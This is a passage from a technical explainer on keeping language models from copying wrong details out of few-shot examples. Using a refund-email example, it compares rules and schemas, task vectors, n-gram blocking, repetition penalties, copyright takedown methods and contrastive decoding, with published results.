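The same paper also tested prompts that gave the formula and full derivation for the problem being solved. Accuracy rose to 98.6–99.7%, but the model only had to follow the steps it was given. Derivations for other problems in the same field restored only part of the accuracy lost with the plain examples. The case for replacing examples is therefore strongest when someone can state the task's rule exactly, as with the refund term.

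A model can also write the rule. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) gives a prompt for turning examples into reusable notes on their "pattern, format, criterion, or strategy" without solving the new case. Given the original refund samples, the model might well write that the shop always promises 5 days, but an employee can read that note and correct it once, before any customer gets an email.

The description may not get the format and tone right without examples, which Anthropic calls one of the most reliable ways to control both. A schema, a fixed list of fields with the type of value each must contain, solves the format problem. Anthropic's structured outputs feature forces a response to follow such a schema. The model fills in the order number, the refund term and a sentence about the fault, and ordinary software inserts them into the shop's standard email, so the layout and the apology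 are the same every time. The model could still put a wrong number in the refund field, but it has no sample to copy one from.

Models also copy from instructions. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) finds that they copy a requirement's wording into their text instead of carrying it out, and that making the requirement more general reduces this. Smaller models did this more in the GPT-5 family, but larger models did it more in Claude 4.5 and Llama 3. If the shop's description asks for "a warm and sincere apology", some customers may receive an email that begins "Please accept our warm and sincere apology".

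### How much a prompt can leave out

Shortening a description too much removes details the model needs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *IdeaAnchor*, though with a reference text rather than few-shot examples. They wanted to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, to propose research ideas based on a set of earlier papers. To produce training data, they showed the model a reference text derived from a real later paper. The text explained what each earlier paper contributed, which gap the later paper filled and what a good idea should include. The model had to use this guidance without mentioning it, because the finished model would not have it.

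They tried seven ways of giving the model this information and generated 50 outputs with each, five for each of ten problems. Leakage is the share of outputs that referred to or quoted the reference text. Compliance is the share of the criteria for a good idea that the outputs met, according to an AI judge. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| What the model received | Leakage | Compliance | ROUGE-L |
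|---|---|---|---|
| The text, inserted plainly | 100% | 0.836 | 0.147 |
| The text, presented as the model's own knowledge | 0% | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| Single keywords | 0% | 0.522 | 0.164 |
| A list of qualities that the output should have | 4% | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| The text, to check and revise its own first draft | 4% | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| The text, as a guide while exploring, reflecting and refining | 4% | 0.955 | 0.186 |
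| Only the importance of each type of criterion | 2% | 0.701 | 0.156 |

Keywords prevented leakage but left out so much that the outputs met only about half of the criteria. Presenting the same text as the model's own knowledge also brought leakage to 0%, and the outputs still met every criterion. The differences between 0% and 4% mean little, since 4% is only two outputs. In two of the three methods with 4%, both outputs were false alarms caused by the ordinary use of the word "criterion". Even with 0 leaks in 50 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

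Presenting the refund samples as the model's own knowledge could backfire. Chen, Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to use the content without mentioning it, so they did not count such use as leakage. Here, the model might never mention the samples and still promise 5 days. The list of qualities is a better fit because it would contain no refund term to copy. It could call for a specific apology, a refund term that matches the request and a length of under 120 words.

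### Replacing the examples with a task vector

An engineer who can change a model's activations can also replace the examples with a task vector saved from an earlier run on them. The new run then has no example text for an induction head to match.

A vector made from the three original emails may still encode the 5. The engineer can reduce this risk by averaging vectors from many sets of sample emails with different refund terms, so that no single number dominates.

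*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) describes a related method that keeps the model's internal vectors from every layer at the examples' labels and the words that mark the format, and discards the rest of the example text. On four classification tasks, GPT-J chose the same label as with the full examples 89% of the time. It did so only 53% of the time when the prompt instead contained just the text of the labels and format words, so the vectors carried much more information than the words. But the vectors also give attention heads something to copy from, since each label's vector probably still identifies the label.

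A model may need the signal from examples more than their words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies models that complete three-token patterns of arbitrary tokens. The circuit for this task was already working before the prompt contained enough examples for the model to be accurate, and further examples strengthened the circuit's signal. An inserted vector could in principle strengthen it too, without adding words to copy.

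Task vectors are still far from replacing the examples in the refund email prompt, because the evidence for them comes mostly from simple tasks with one-word answers. A vector might help the model decide whether a customer paid by card or bank transfer. A clear rule and a schema are more practical for writing the whole email without examples, and they work with a hosted model.

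## Blocking repeated word sequences during decoding

If the samples have to stay in the prompt, the engineer can intervene during decoding, when software uses the model's logits to choose each next token. The simplest method, n-gram blocking, forbids any n-gram (a run of *n* tokens) that appears in the samples. It needs no training, but the software must be able to change the logits at every step, which usually means running a copy of the model.

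### The algorithm

Before the model starts writing, the software stores every run of *n* tokens in the sample emails. A text of *T* tokens has *T* − *n* + 1 such runs. At each step of the new draft, the software then does the following:

1. It takes the last *n* − 1 tokens of the draft.
2. It looks for stored runs that begin with those tokens.
3. It sets the logit of the last token in each of those runs to minus infinity, so that token's probability becomes zero.
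4. It chooses among the remaining tokens as usual.

Suppose *n* is 4, each word or punctuation mark is one token, and the samples contain the sentence "We will return your money within 5 working days." This sentence has ten tokens and therefore seven four-token runs, including "your money within 5" and "within 5 working days".

The new draft has reached "You should receive the refund within". No stored sequence begins with "the refund within", so the model can write "5" and then "working". The last three tokens are now "within 5 working", so the software blocks "days". The model might write "day" instead, and the customer would read "within 5 working day", which still contains the wrong number.

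The ban would have blocked the 5 if the draft had read "Expect your money within", because "your money within 5" is a stored sequence. So whether the ban blocks the 5 depends on the words before it.

The same rule also blocks text that the shop needs. Suppose every email must include the sentence "This does not affect your statutory rights." After "This does not", the software forbids "affect", so the model may write "change" instead, which the shop's lawyers have not approved. After "your statutory rights", it forbids the full stop. The field label "Order number:" has only three tokens, but the line break before it makes four, so the software forbids the colon. Another program that searches for this label would miss the order number.

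### Choosing *n* and exempting required text

With *n* = 2, the software would forbid "5" after "within", regardless of the words before "within". It would also forbid ordinary pairs such as "Thank you" and "your order". With *n* = 10, it would allow most ordinary phrases, but it would also allow "within 5 working days" unless the draft also copied the words around it.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues chose *n* = 10 for MemFree, a form of n-gram blocking that stores sequences from the model's training data instead of the prompt (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). They reasoned that very short sequences are often common phrases, while a large *n* misses shorter passages that are still distinctive.

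Even ten tokens can be too few for names and legal language. For example, the filter blocked part of "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". It matched 3% of the ten-token runs in a set of reference summaries of US bills. 89% of the summaries contained at least one match, so a model using MemFree could not have reproduced those summaries exactly. Some of the matches were false, because MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that matches every stored run but also about 1% of other runs. An engineer with three sample emails can avoid this error by storing the exact runs.

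The right *n* also depends on the language. GPT-Neo, the model in these tests, has a vocabulary built for English and splits words in other languages into more tokens, so ten tokens cover less text. In one Russian dataset, 43% of the ten-token runs were in the filter.

An allow-list exempts text that the model must repeat. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving acceptable sources, such as Wikipedia and legal documents, out of the filter. The shop could mark its labels, standard apology and legal sentence, and store no run that overlaps them. Runs that only partly overlap need to be exempt too, because if the sign-off "Kind regards" follows the legal sentence, the stored run "statutory rights. Kind" would still block "Kind".

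The engineer can instead list only the forbidden phrases. The open-source library described in Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* has a setting for this, `bad_words_ids`. The engineer has to list the right tokens, since a word with a space before it is usually a different token from the same word without one. The shop could forbid "within 5" for bank transfers and allow it for cards. But if its software can already identify the wrong term, it can probably identify the right one too and could insert it into the email directly.

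### Blocking against the examples, the prompt or the output

So far the software has stored runs only from the sample emails. If it also stores the customer's request, it will forbid the text the model has to copy. The request contains "Order number: 48213", so the software will forbid "482" after "Order number:", and it will forbid "14" after "Refund term:".

Hugging Face's best-known blocking setting, `no_repeat_ngram_size`, stops decoder-only models from repeating sequences of a chosen length from the prompt as well as from their own output. These models, which include most large language models, read the prompt and their output as one sequence. The documentation notes that the setting takes the prompt into account, but this is easy to overlook because the name suggests a rule about the output.

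| Source of the forbidden runs | How to set it up for a decoder-only model | Effect on the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | A custom function | Blocks wording from the samples, including required text that isn't exempt |
| Whole prompt | `encoder_no_repeat_ngram_size` | Also blocks details from the request |
| Prompt and output | `no_repeat_ngram_size` | Also blocks wording used earlier in the draft |
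| Output only | A custom function | Doesn't block the first copy of a sample phrase |

Hugging Face says that the whole-prompt setting was meant to make chatbots more talkative. In its demonstration, Alice says that she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. Without the setting, the model has Bob repeat her words, and with it Bob says that his cats are very cute. Hugging Face also warns in its documentation that blocking repeated pairs of tokens in an article about New York might limit the city's name to one appearance.

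The examples-only version is the sensible choice for the refund email, and the custom function it needs is short. Ippolito and colleagues publish a version of MemFree for Hugging Face's library, and an engineer could replace its filter with the word sequences from the samples.

### Repetition, frequency and presence penalties

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, without forbidding them. They look at single tokens, not runs. If *z* is the logit of such a token, the repetition penalty replaces it with:

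- *z* / *θ* if *z* is positive
- *z* × *θ* if *z* is negative

The strength *θ* is greater than 1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3. The two cases are necessary because dividing a negative logit by *θ* would raise it (−12 divided by 1.2 is −10). *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, prints a simplified formula that always divides, which would make some repeated tokens more likely.

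The frequency and presence penalties subtract instead:

new logit = *z* − *α* × (number of earlier appearances) − *β* (if the token has appeared at all)

Here *α* is the frequency penalty and *β* the presence penalty.

Suppose that after "within" the logits are 12 for "5", 10 for "14" and 9.4 for "7", a number that isn't in the prompt. If the repetition penalty counts the prompt, it lowers both "5" and "14". At a strength of 1.2 they fall to 10 and 8.3, and "5" still has the highest logit. At 1.3 they fall to 9.2 and 7.7, and "7" has the highest. The penalty has replaced a copying error with an invented number and made the right answer, "14", less likely.

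A penalty strength that works for one model may not suit another. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the effect of the penalty. If all three logits above were 10 points higher, the model would behave identically without a penalty. But a penalty of strength 1.2 would lower "5" from 22 to 18.3, making "7", at 19.4, the most likely token. As its title indicates, the paper also covers damage to structured output, which repetition penalties are likely to cause because such formats repeat the same field names and punctuation many times.

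Software differs in which tokens it counts. Hugging Face's repetition penalty includes the prompt by default and applies once per token, however often the token appears. Engineers can exclude the prompt, but then the first "5" in the draft gets no penalty. The library also has an opposite setting, `encoder_repetition_penalty`, which makes tokens from the prompt more likely and is meant to reduce made-up content in summaries.

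*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *MAGA-Bench* define the frequency and presence penalties as counting only tokens that the model has generated. So defined, neither penalty can prevent the first copy of an answer from a prompt example. They are better suited to stopping loops, in which a model writes the same thing over and over. *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a newer penalty, tests for such loops partly by searching for strings that occur at least 20 times.

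Commercial services still offer these penalties, though not for every model. Microsoft lists a presence penalty from −2 to 2 in its reference for OpenAI models on Azure. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an open specification for model services, includes presence and frequency penalties. Both documents describe the penalties as applying to "the text so far", which may or may not include the prompt.

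OpenAI's support is less consistent. A thread on its developer forum, *Missing presence and frequency penalty parameters in the playground*, reports that the controls are missing for the newer Responses interface but remain for the older Chat Completions. Third-party notes from March 2026, *openai chat completions*, list both penalties as unsupported by reasoning models. Another forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that some of these models accept them when reasoning is turned off, though this is undocumented. Developers should therefore test the exact model and interface they plan to use.

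### MemFree and near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested the MemFree filter on GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by giving the model the beginnings of passages from its training data. Without the filter, the model continued more than 12,000 of them word for word. With the filter, it did so for only four, all of which were too rare in the training data for the filter to have stored their word sequences.

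However, many outputs were still close copies. The filter didn't block them because they contained misspellings, different spacing or punctuation, or "&" instead of "and". Most outputs of 50 tokens needed fewer than five changes. After each change, the model could resume copying the original text until the next run of ten tokens was nearly complete.

The filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a similar weakness. It hid suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues changed the variable names at the start of a well-known function to French, Copilot completed the function with French names, and the filter did not hide it.

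In the refund email, "within five working days" would pass an exact filter in the same way. Ignoring case, spacing and punctuation when comparing word sequences would catch some of the cases that an exact filter misses, but not this one.

### CoTaEval: blocking text from the prompt

MemFree was built to block copying from training data, while examples are in the prompt. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested copying from both sources with a benchmark called CoTaEval. In the prompt test, they gave the model a whole news article or book chapter, followed by its opening words, and had it continue. This resembles copying from an example, except that here the obvious continuation is the text the model should avoid.

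They compared three methods on this test. One was an instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text, another was MemFree, and the third added random noise to the logits of the most likely tokens. For each method they report a win rate, the probability that it beats another randomly chosen method on one of eight measures of similarity to the original. They also asked questions about the articles and scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The table shows the results for news, with the win rate first and the F1 score second:

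| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 54 | 16% / 60 | 16% / 63 |
| Instruction | 59% / 54 | 28% / 59 | 19% / 63 |
| Random noise | 47% / 19 | 69% / 12 | 71% / 13 |
| MemFree (*n* = 6) | 46% / 47 | 63% / 51 | 72% / 56 |

MemFree reduced similarity in all three models but lowered F1 by 7 to 8 points. Noise removed most of the models' ability to answer. The instruction hardly lowered F1, but its benefit varied greatly between models, and it worked largely by making the model refuse to continue. Refusing is acceptable when the text is a copyrighted article, but it doesn't help a customer who is waiting for a refund.

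When MemFree blocked only longer word sequences, it prevented less copying but also lowered the F1 score less. In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B, its win rate fell from 63% with *n* = 6 to 48% with *n* = 12 and 43% with *n* = 24, while the F1 score rose from 47 to 54, the same as without blocking. These win rates compare only the three settings and the unmodified model, so they differ from those in the table.

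Accuracy falls because the model can get past the filter by changing a fact. One article in the prompt mentioned "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season". With MemFree, the model wrote "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season" and also changed a Category 3 hurricane to Category 2. Numbers are especially vulnerable because a slightly altered number is often still plausible, and they are the most important details in the refund email.

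For text learned in training, Wei and colleagues added two more kinds of method:

- Reversed context-aware decoding finds the protected passage, runs the model a second time with that passage in the prompt, and lowers the tokens that the passage makes more likely.
- Unlearning trains the model to forget the protected text. They tried four versions. One raises the model's loss on that text. Two do this while trying to preserve what the model learned from other articles. The last trains it to answer "I don't know".

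Reversed context-aware decoding had a win rate of 42%, compared with 25% for MemFree and 20% for no method, but ran at about half the normal speed. Its F1 score stayed at 40.5, mainly because it did nothing unless it found a close match. When Wei and colleagues made it retrieve the right article for every question, the score fell to 5.7. The best unlearning versions had win rates above 60%, but all four lowered the F1 score to between 17 and 28.

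Wei and colleagues tested neither method on text in the prompt. Unlearning wouldn't suit the refund emails anyway, because the model would have to be retrained whenever the shop changed its samples.

### Newer methods and their costs

Later comparisons confirm that exact blocking is fast but lowers quality. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested MemFree with *n* from 3 to 10 on much larger models that had memorized novels. The target was to remove at least 75% of the copying beyond that of a model trained only on openly licensed text. MemFree reached this target in one of six comparisons, where 37% of the claims in its biographies were correct and its fluency score was 3.2 out of 5. The paper's own method scored 53% and 4.0.

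Anchored decoding keeps the large model's next-token probabilities close to those of a small model that has never seen the protected books. In the same comparison, it made generation about 1.1 times slower, while MemFree caused no measurable slowdown. The method doesn't transfer directly to prompt examples, because a small model given the same prompt can copy them too.

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) switches off internal features that respond mainly to protected text. On news questions, this lowered Gemma 2 9B's F1 score from 60.9 to 59.4, while MemFree lowered it to 55.9. SCOPE depends on protected and ordinary text activating different features, so it may be hard to separate a wrong "5 working days" for a bank transfer from a correct "5 working days" for a card payment.

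A method that needs no access to the logits is more practical for customers of a hosted model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, let the model finish its answer before checking it. Their system, BloomScrub, works as follows:

1. It searches the answer for strings of at least 25 characters that appear in the protected texts, and joins overlapping matches.
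2. If a match is too long, it lists the matches and asks a model to rewrite the answer without them.
3. It repeats the check and the rewriting up to a fixed number of times.
4. If a long match still remains, it can refuse to answer.

In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on New York Times articles, MemFree reduced the longest match with the original article from 542 characters to 73, and BloomScrub reduced it to 54. MemFree lowered the F1 score on questions about the articles from 47.9 to 45.0, and BloomScrub lowered it only to 47.8.

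Rewriting avoids MemFree's broken grammar because the model can change a whole sentence, while MemFree keeps the first *n* − 1 tokens of a copied run and changes only the next one. It can also keep text that has no good substitute, such as a church's 62-character full name. Rewriting requires at least one more model call whenever the system finds a long match.

A 25-character limit is too long for the refund email, since "within 5 working days" has only 21 characters. Even with a lower limit, the rewriting model might produce "in five business days". To correct the term, the model would need the request as well as the list of matches.

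### Why the model paraphrases

Blocking rules out a token but doesn't change how the model ranks the others. Suppose that after "within" the model gives "5" a probability of 70%, "five" 15%, "14" 10% and all other tokens 5%. If the software forbids "5", the other probabilities are scaled up by the same factor so that they total 100%. "Five" rises to 50% and "14" to 33%, so "five" is still more likely than "14".

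The software could also forbid "five", and "14" would then rank first. But the attention heads would still carry the samples' refund period into the draft, and the model might write "You should have your money by this time next week." No list of forbidden word sequences can cover every way of promising the money in five days.

Blocking is more useful when the model copies long stretches of text word for word. If it keeps repeating a sentence about a broken vase from the prompt examples, banning only the six- or eight-token sequences in that sentence will make it write something else. The engineer still has to check that the new sentence describes the cracked lamp the model was asked about, rather than paraphrasing the one about the vase.

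## Contrastive decoding: comparing predictions under different prompts

Unlike blocking, contrastive decoding can change how the model ranks tokens relative to each other. At every step, the software computes two sets of logits for the next token, one from the normal prompt and one from a comparison prompt or a different model, and uses the difference between them to adjust the scores. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines contrastive decoding as a search for the token that maximizes a weighted difference between two sets of logits.

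Anything that raises a token's score equally in both runs cancels out of the difference, leaving only the effect of what the engineer changed. The comparison prompt therefore determines what the method removes or strengthens. If it has no sample emails, the difference includes the effects of their layout and tone as well as the copied "5". If it pairs the same emails with the wrong requests, both prompts contain the "5" and the layout, so the difference mainly reflects how each email depends on its request.

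### Subtracting the effect of the examples

The most direct version runs the model with and without the sample emails, and removes a share *b* of the difference:

z′ = z_with − b(z_with − z_without)

Suppose the draft has reached "within" and the model is choosing between the copied "5", the correct "14" and a "7" that isn't in the prompt:

| Token | With samples | Without samples | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
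|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| "14" | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.27 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| "7" | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

At *b* = 0.3 the right answer is only slightly ahead, so software that samples from the probabilities, instead of always taking the top token, would still write "5" about as often as "14". At *b* = 1 the examples have no effect, and the shop could get the same result with less computation by deleting them. At *b* = 2 the method pushes the model away from the examples, and the invented "7" becomes the top token because the examples had made it less likely.

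*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact value of *b* at which the two answers change places. It is the copied answer's lead with the samples, divided by the sum of that lead and the right answer's lead without them. Here that is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.0), or about 0.29. The formula also implies that the method can't work if "5" is ahead even without the samples, because then no *b* between 0 and 1 puts "14" first. The method therefore suits the refund term, which the model can find in the request, but not a rule that the model can learn only from the examples.

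Jiang and colleagues tested the same calculation on factual questions with a passage in the prompt. Some passages were misleading, and the model knew the right answer without them. Others were helpful, and the model didn't know the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right with *b* = 0, 0.25 and 1:

| Model | Misleading passage | Helpful passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5 / 18 / 92 | 59.5 / 71 / 2 |
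| Mistral 7B | 5.3 / 16 / 72 | 91.3 / 66 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 / 4 / 74 | 89.5 / 73 / 0 |

At *b* = 0.25, Mistral gained 11 points on misleading passages but lost 25 on helpful ones. A misleading passage is similar to a sample email with the wrong refund term, and the loss on helpful passages is similar to a loss of in-context learning, so Mistral's result is a poor tradeoff for a method that is supposed to keep what the examples teach. Llama gained on both kinds of passage, possibly because it was less likely to keep generating text after the answer.

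The layout is at risk too, because *b* applies to every token. Suppose the shop signs off with "Kind regards". At the start of the sign-off, "Kind" has a logit of 4.0 with the samples and 1.0 without them, while "Best" has 3.5 with them and 3.0 without. At *b* = 0.3, "Kind" falls to 3.1 and "Best" to 3.35, so the email ends with "Best regards". The sign-off changes at *b* = 0.2, which is lower than the 0.29 needed to correct the refund term.

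### Context-aware decoding and its reversal

The best-known method that compares predictions with and without part of the prompt does the opposite. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to rely more on a document in the prompt and less on outdated knowledge. Their method, context-aware decoding, adds the difference instead of subtracting it:

z′ = z_with + α(z_with − z_without)

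The experiments used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicted what the model had learned. On one set of such questions, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%.

In the refund email, α = 1 would raise "5" to 5.5 and "14" only to 3.7, so the copied answer's lead would grow from 0.4 to 1.8. *Language Models Can See Better* (2025) applies the same sign directly to examples so that a model relies on them more. An engineer who uses a ready-made version of either method has to reverse the sign first.

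In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) allow the strength to be positive or negative, with −1 removing the context completely. Subtracting more than the whole effect of a context doesn't necessarily give a neutral answer. They asked Llama 2 to explain Newton's second law to someone who "got a D- in elementary school science". At −3, which corresponds to *b* = 3, the model gave a formal explanation but called it "the law of torque" and described rotation.

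Reversed context-aware decoding, which Wei and colleagues tested on protected text, works in this range because it starts from the prediction without that text:

z′ = z_without − α(z_with − z_without)

This is the first formula with *b* = 1 + α. In their comparison with anchored decoding, He and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.0, so *b* ran from 1.1 to 2. That range may be reasonable for a novel that the model should not reproduce, but sample emails contain a layout that the shop wants, and any *b* above 1 would actively discourage that layout.

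### True examples against mismatched ones

The second design keeps examples in both prompts, but pairs the inputs and outputs wrongly in the comparison prompt. In-Context Contrastive Decoding, from Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, uses this formula:

z′ = z + a(z − z_neg)

Here *z* comes from the prompt with the true examples and z_neg from a comparison prompt with mismatched ones. Each mismatched example keeps the original label but replaces the input with one that belongs under a different label. If the true prompt has a favorable film review marked "positive", the comparison prompt might have an unfavorable one marked "positive". Each label appears equally often in both prompts, so any boost a label gets merely from appearing in the prompt should be about the same in both.

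Suppose "5" scores 3.0 in both prompts, while "14" scores 2.6 with the true examples and 2.0 with the mismatched ones. With *a* = 1, "5" stays at 3.0 and "14" rises to 3.2. The model therefore chooses "14", the right answer, but "5" still has its boost from copying. If the examples had raised "5" to 3.4 in both prompts, the model would still have copied it.

Peng and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on seven classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts had 16 examples and *a* was 1. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.1 points, but much of the gain came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Qwen2 1.5B's accuracy on that task rose from 72.3% to 86.0%, which accounts for almost two thirds of its average gain. The gains were smaller when software chose examples similar to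 the new input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain fell from 1.8 points to 0.7.

The most useful result for choosing a comparison prompt comes from a test in which only that prompt changed. The formula and the strength stayed the same, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B:

| Comparison prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 77.6% |
| No examples | 73.0% |
| True inputs with changed labels | 77.3% |
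| True labels with changed inputs | 79.4% |

With no examples in the comparison prompt, the method amplifies everything the examples contribute, which presumably includes their label bias. Leaving them out lowered performance by 4.6 points. Changing the labels did little harm but didn't help. Peng and colleagues had avoided changing them because new labels may bring a different bias into the comparison.

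None of this shows that copying errors fell, because Peng and colleagues measured only accuracy. They also leave text generation for future work.

For the refund email, the mismatched prompt needs more varied samples than the shop started with. If all three emails promise 5 days and all three customers paid by card, swapping the emails doesn't change the refund term paired with each request. The shop would have to include a request from a bank-transfer customer with a 14-day term and pair it with an email that promises 5 days. The difference between the prompts would then reflect the rule "use the term in the request", while the layout would cancel out.

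The method also needs a model that responds to how the examples pair inputs with labels. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, used shuffled labels to separate models that learn a new rule from the examples from models that only tolerate more of them, and found that some models only tolerate them. Such a model would give nearly the same logits for true and mismatched examples, leaving little difference to amplify. An engineer can check for this by running both prompts on a few dozen cases before implementing the method.

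### Replacing one part of the prompt

The comparison prompt can change something other than the examples. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested two narrower changes on questions about a passage. One comparison prompt replaced the passage with an unrelated one. The other kept the passage but reversed the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge.

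They first measured how much each change lowered the log-probability of the model's answer. The passage had a larger effect than the instruction, by a median factor of 22 across six models. But the instruction's effect depended more on whether the passage contradicted what the model had memorized. When the passage agreed instead, the instruction's effect was 59% smaller, while the passage's effect was only 31% smaller.

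Their method therefore adds both differences, with a strength of 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. The table compares it with methods that use a single comparison prompt. The scores are averages over the six models, mostly for word overlap with the right answer:

| What the comparison prompt changes | Passage contradicts the model's memory | Passage agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 60.3 | 74.7 |
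| Passage removed (context-aware decoding) | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Passage replaced | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Instruction reversed | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Both changes, in separate prompts | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding gained the most on contradictory passages, but on the other passages it made the model answer wrongly 7.1% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 3.7% for the new method. For example, when asked who plays Zooey in a film, Llama 3.1 8B with context-aware decoding gave the character's full name, "Zooey Rice", instead of the actor's. Lee and colleagues explain that subtracting the prediction made without the passage favors tokens that are unlikely without it. The model already knew the actor's name, so the passage did little to raise that name's probability.

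A reversed instruction seems to suit the refund email. The normal prompt would tell the model to take the refund term from the request, and the comparison prompt would tell it to take the term from the samples. Suppose the reversed instruction raises the score for "5" from 3.0 to 3.4 and lowers the score for "14" from 2.6 to 1.6. At a strength of 1, the final scores are 2.6 for "5" and 3.6 for "14". Both prompts contain the samples, so their effect on the layout should mostly cancel out. For a customer who paid by card, both instructions lead to "5", so the method should change little. However, Lee and colleagues tested only short answers, and their passages were not examples of a task.

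Contrastive decoding can work better when the comparison prompt changes an instruction instead of deleting it. In one test, the model had to end a well-known quotation with an unusual word, and it succeeded 66.0% of the time without contrastive decoding. Comparing with a prompt that had no instruction raised this to 69.1%, and comparing with one that asked for a different ending raised it to 72.0%.

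The engineer could make subtraction more selective in the same way, by changing every 5 in the samples to a 9 instead of deleting the samples. Suppose "5" scores 3.0 with the original samples and 0.5 with the altered ones, "9" scores the reverse, and "14" scores 2.6 with both. At *b* = 0.5, the formula averages the two runs, giving 1.75 for "5" and "9" and 2.6 for "14". The sign-off keeps its full score because it appears in both sets of samples. At *b* = 1, the shop would be using only the altered samples, and the model might copy the 9. This example only shows the arithmetic, but an engineer with access to the logits could test the method in an afternoon.

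### A strong model against a weak one

Contrastive decoding originally compared two models on the same prompt. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to improve long texts, on the reasoning that short, generic or repetitive continuations are likely under any model, including a weak one. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to reasoning problems with this formula:

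z′ = (1 + β)z_strong − βz_weak

The strong model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, and the weak one had 1.5 billion. With β = 0.5, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 51.0% to 56.8%. With β = 1, it fell to 44.6%. Using a weak model with 7 billion parameters also lowered accuracy, apparently because it had learned too many of the strong model's abilities.

O'Brien and Lewis also measured copying, so their results are the most direct evidence for any of these methods. They compared 26,000 solutions written with the method against 26,000 written without it and found less reuse of tokens from the prompt. The solutions were about the same length and followed the examples' format about equally often, so the method hadn't reduced copying by disrupting the format. But they measured overlap with the question the model was solving, not copying of an example's answer, and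 some of that overlap may have been necessary.

The method slightly reduced factual recall. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on science questions and from 72.2% to 69.9% on trivia. In a hand check of 100 math problems, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, although missing steps and misunderstandings became rarer. A weak model can also be good at things the user wants, such as copying order numbers, and the formula penalizes those too.

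O'Brien and Lewis also tried using the strong model itself as the comparison, prompted with incorrect solutions as examples. This raised GSM8K accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%, because the wrong examples didn't weaken the model enough. It still solved 41.3% of the problems with them, compared with 13.5% when the examples had no written reasoning. Mismatched examples have the same limitation, because a model keeps much of the benefit of examples even when their answers are wrong.

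More recently, *CopyShield* (2026) trains a second model, with 1 billion parameters, on protected text until it overpredicts that text, and then subtracts its logits from the main model's. A shop could train such a model on its sample emails, but the model would learn the greeting and sign-off as well as the refund term, so the subtraction would suppress all three.

### The plausibility cut-off

Subtraction can promote a token that makes no sense. Suppose a copyright sign has a logit of −4 with the true examples and −12 with the mismatched ones. With *a* = 1, its score is −4 + 8 = 4, higher than the 3.2 for "14", so the customer would read that the money will arrive "within ©".

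Li and colleagues' solution was to consider only tokens whose probability under the normal prompt is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, usually one tenth. In logits, this plausibility cut-off is the highest logit plus ln 0.1, or 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7 here. It removes the copyright sign and keeps "5" and "14". It also keeps "7", whose logit is 0.8, so it doesn't protect against plausible wrong numbers.

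*CopyShield* uses a cut-off of one tenth, as do O'Brien and Lewis. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a similar cut-off to a method that strengthens a model's system prompt, and reports that it works well in practice. The formula for context-aware decoding has no cut-off. When Jiang and colleagues ran this method at high strength, Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of website text.

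The cut-off is less necessary when *b* is between 0 and 1, because each new logit then lies between the two original ones. It can also prevent the correction. If the samples make the model 90% sure of "5", the cut-off is 9%, and a "14" with a probability of 6% is excluded before the comparison begins. This becomes more likely as the copying gets worse, so an engineer may need a lower cut-off or none at all.

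### Adjusting the strength at each step

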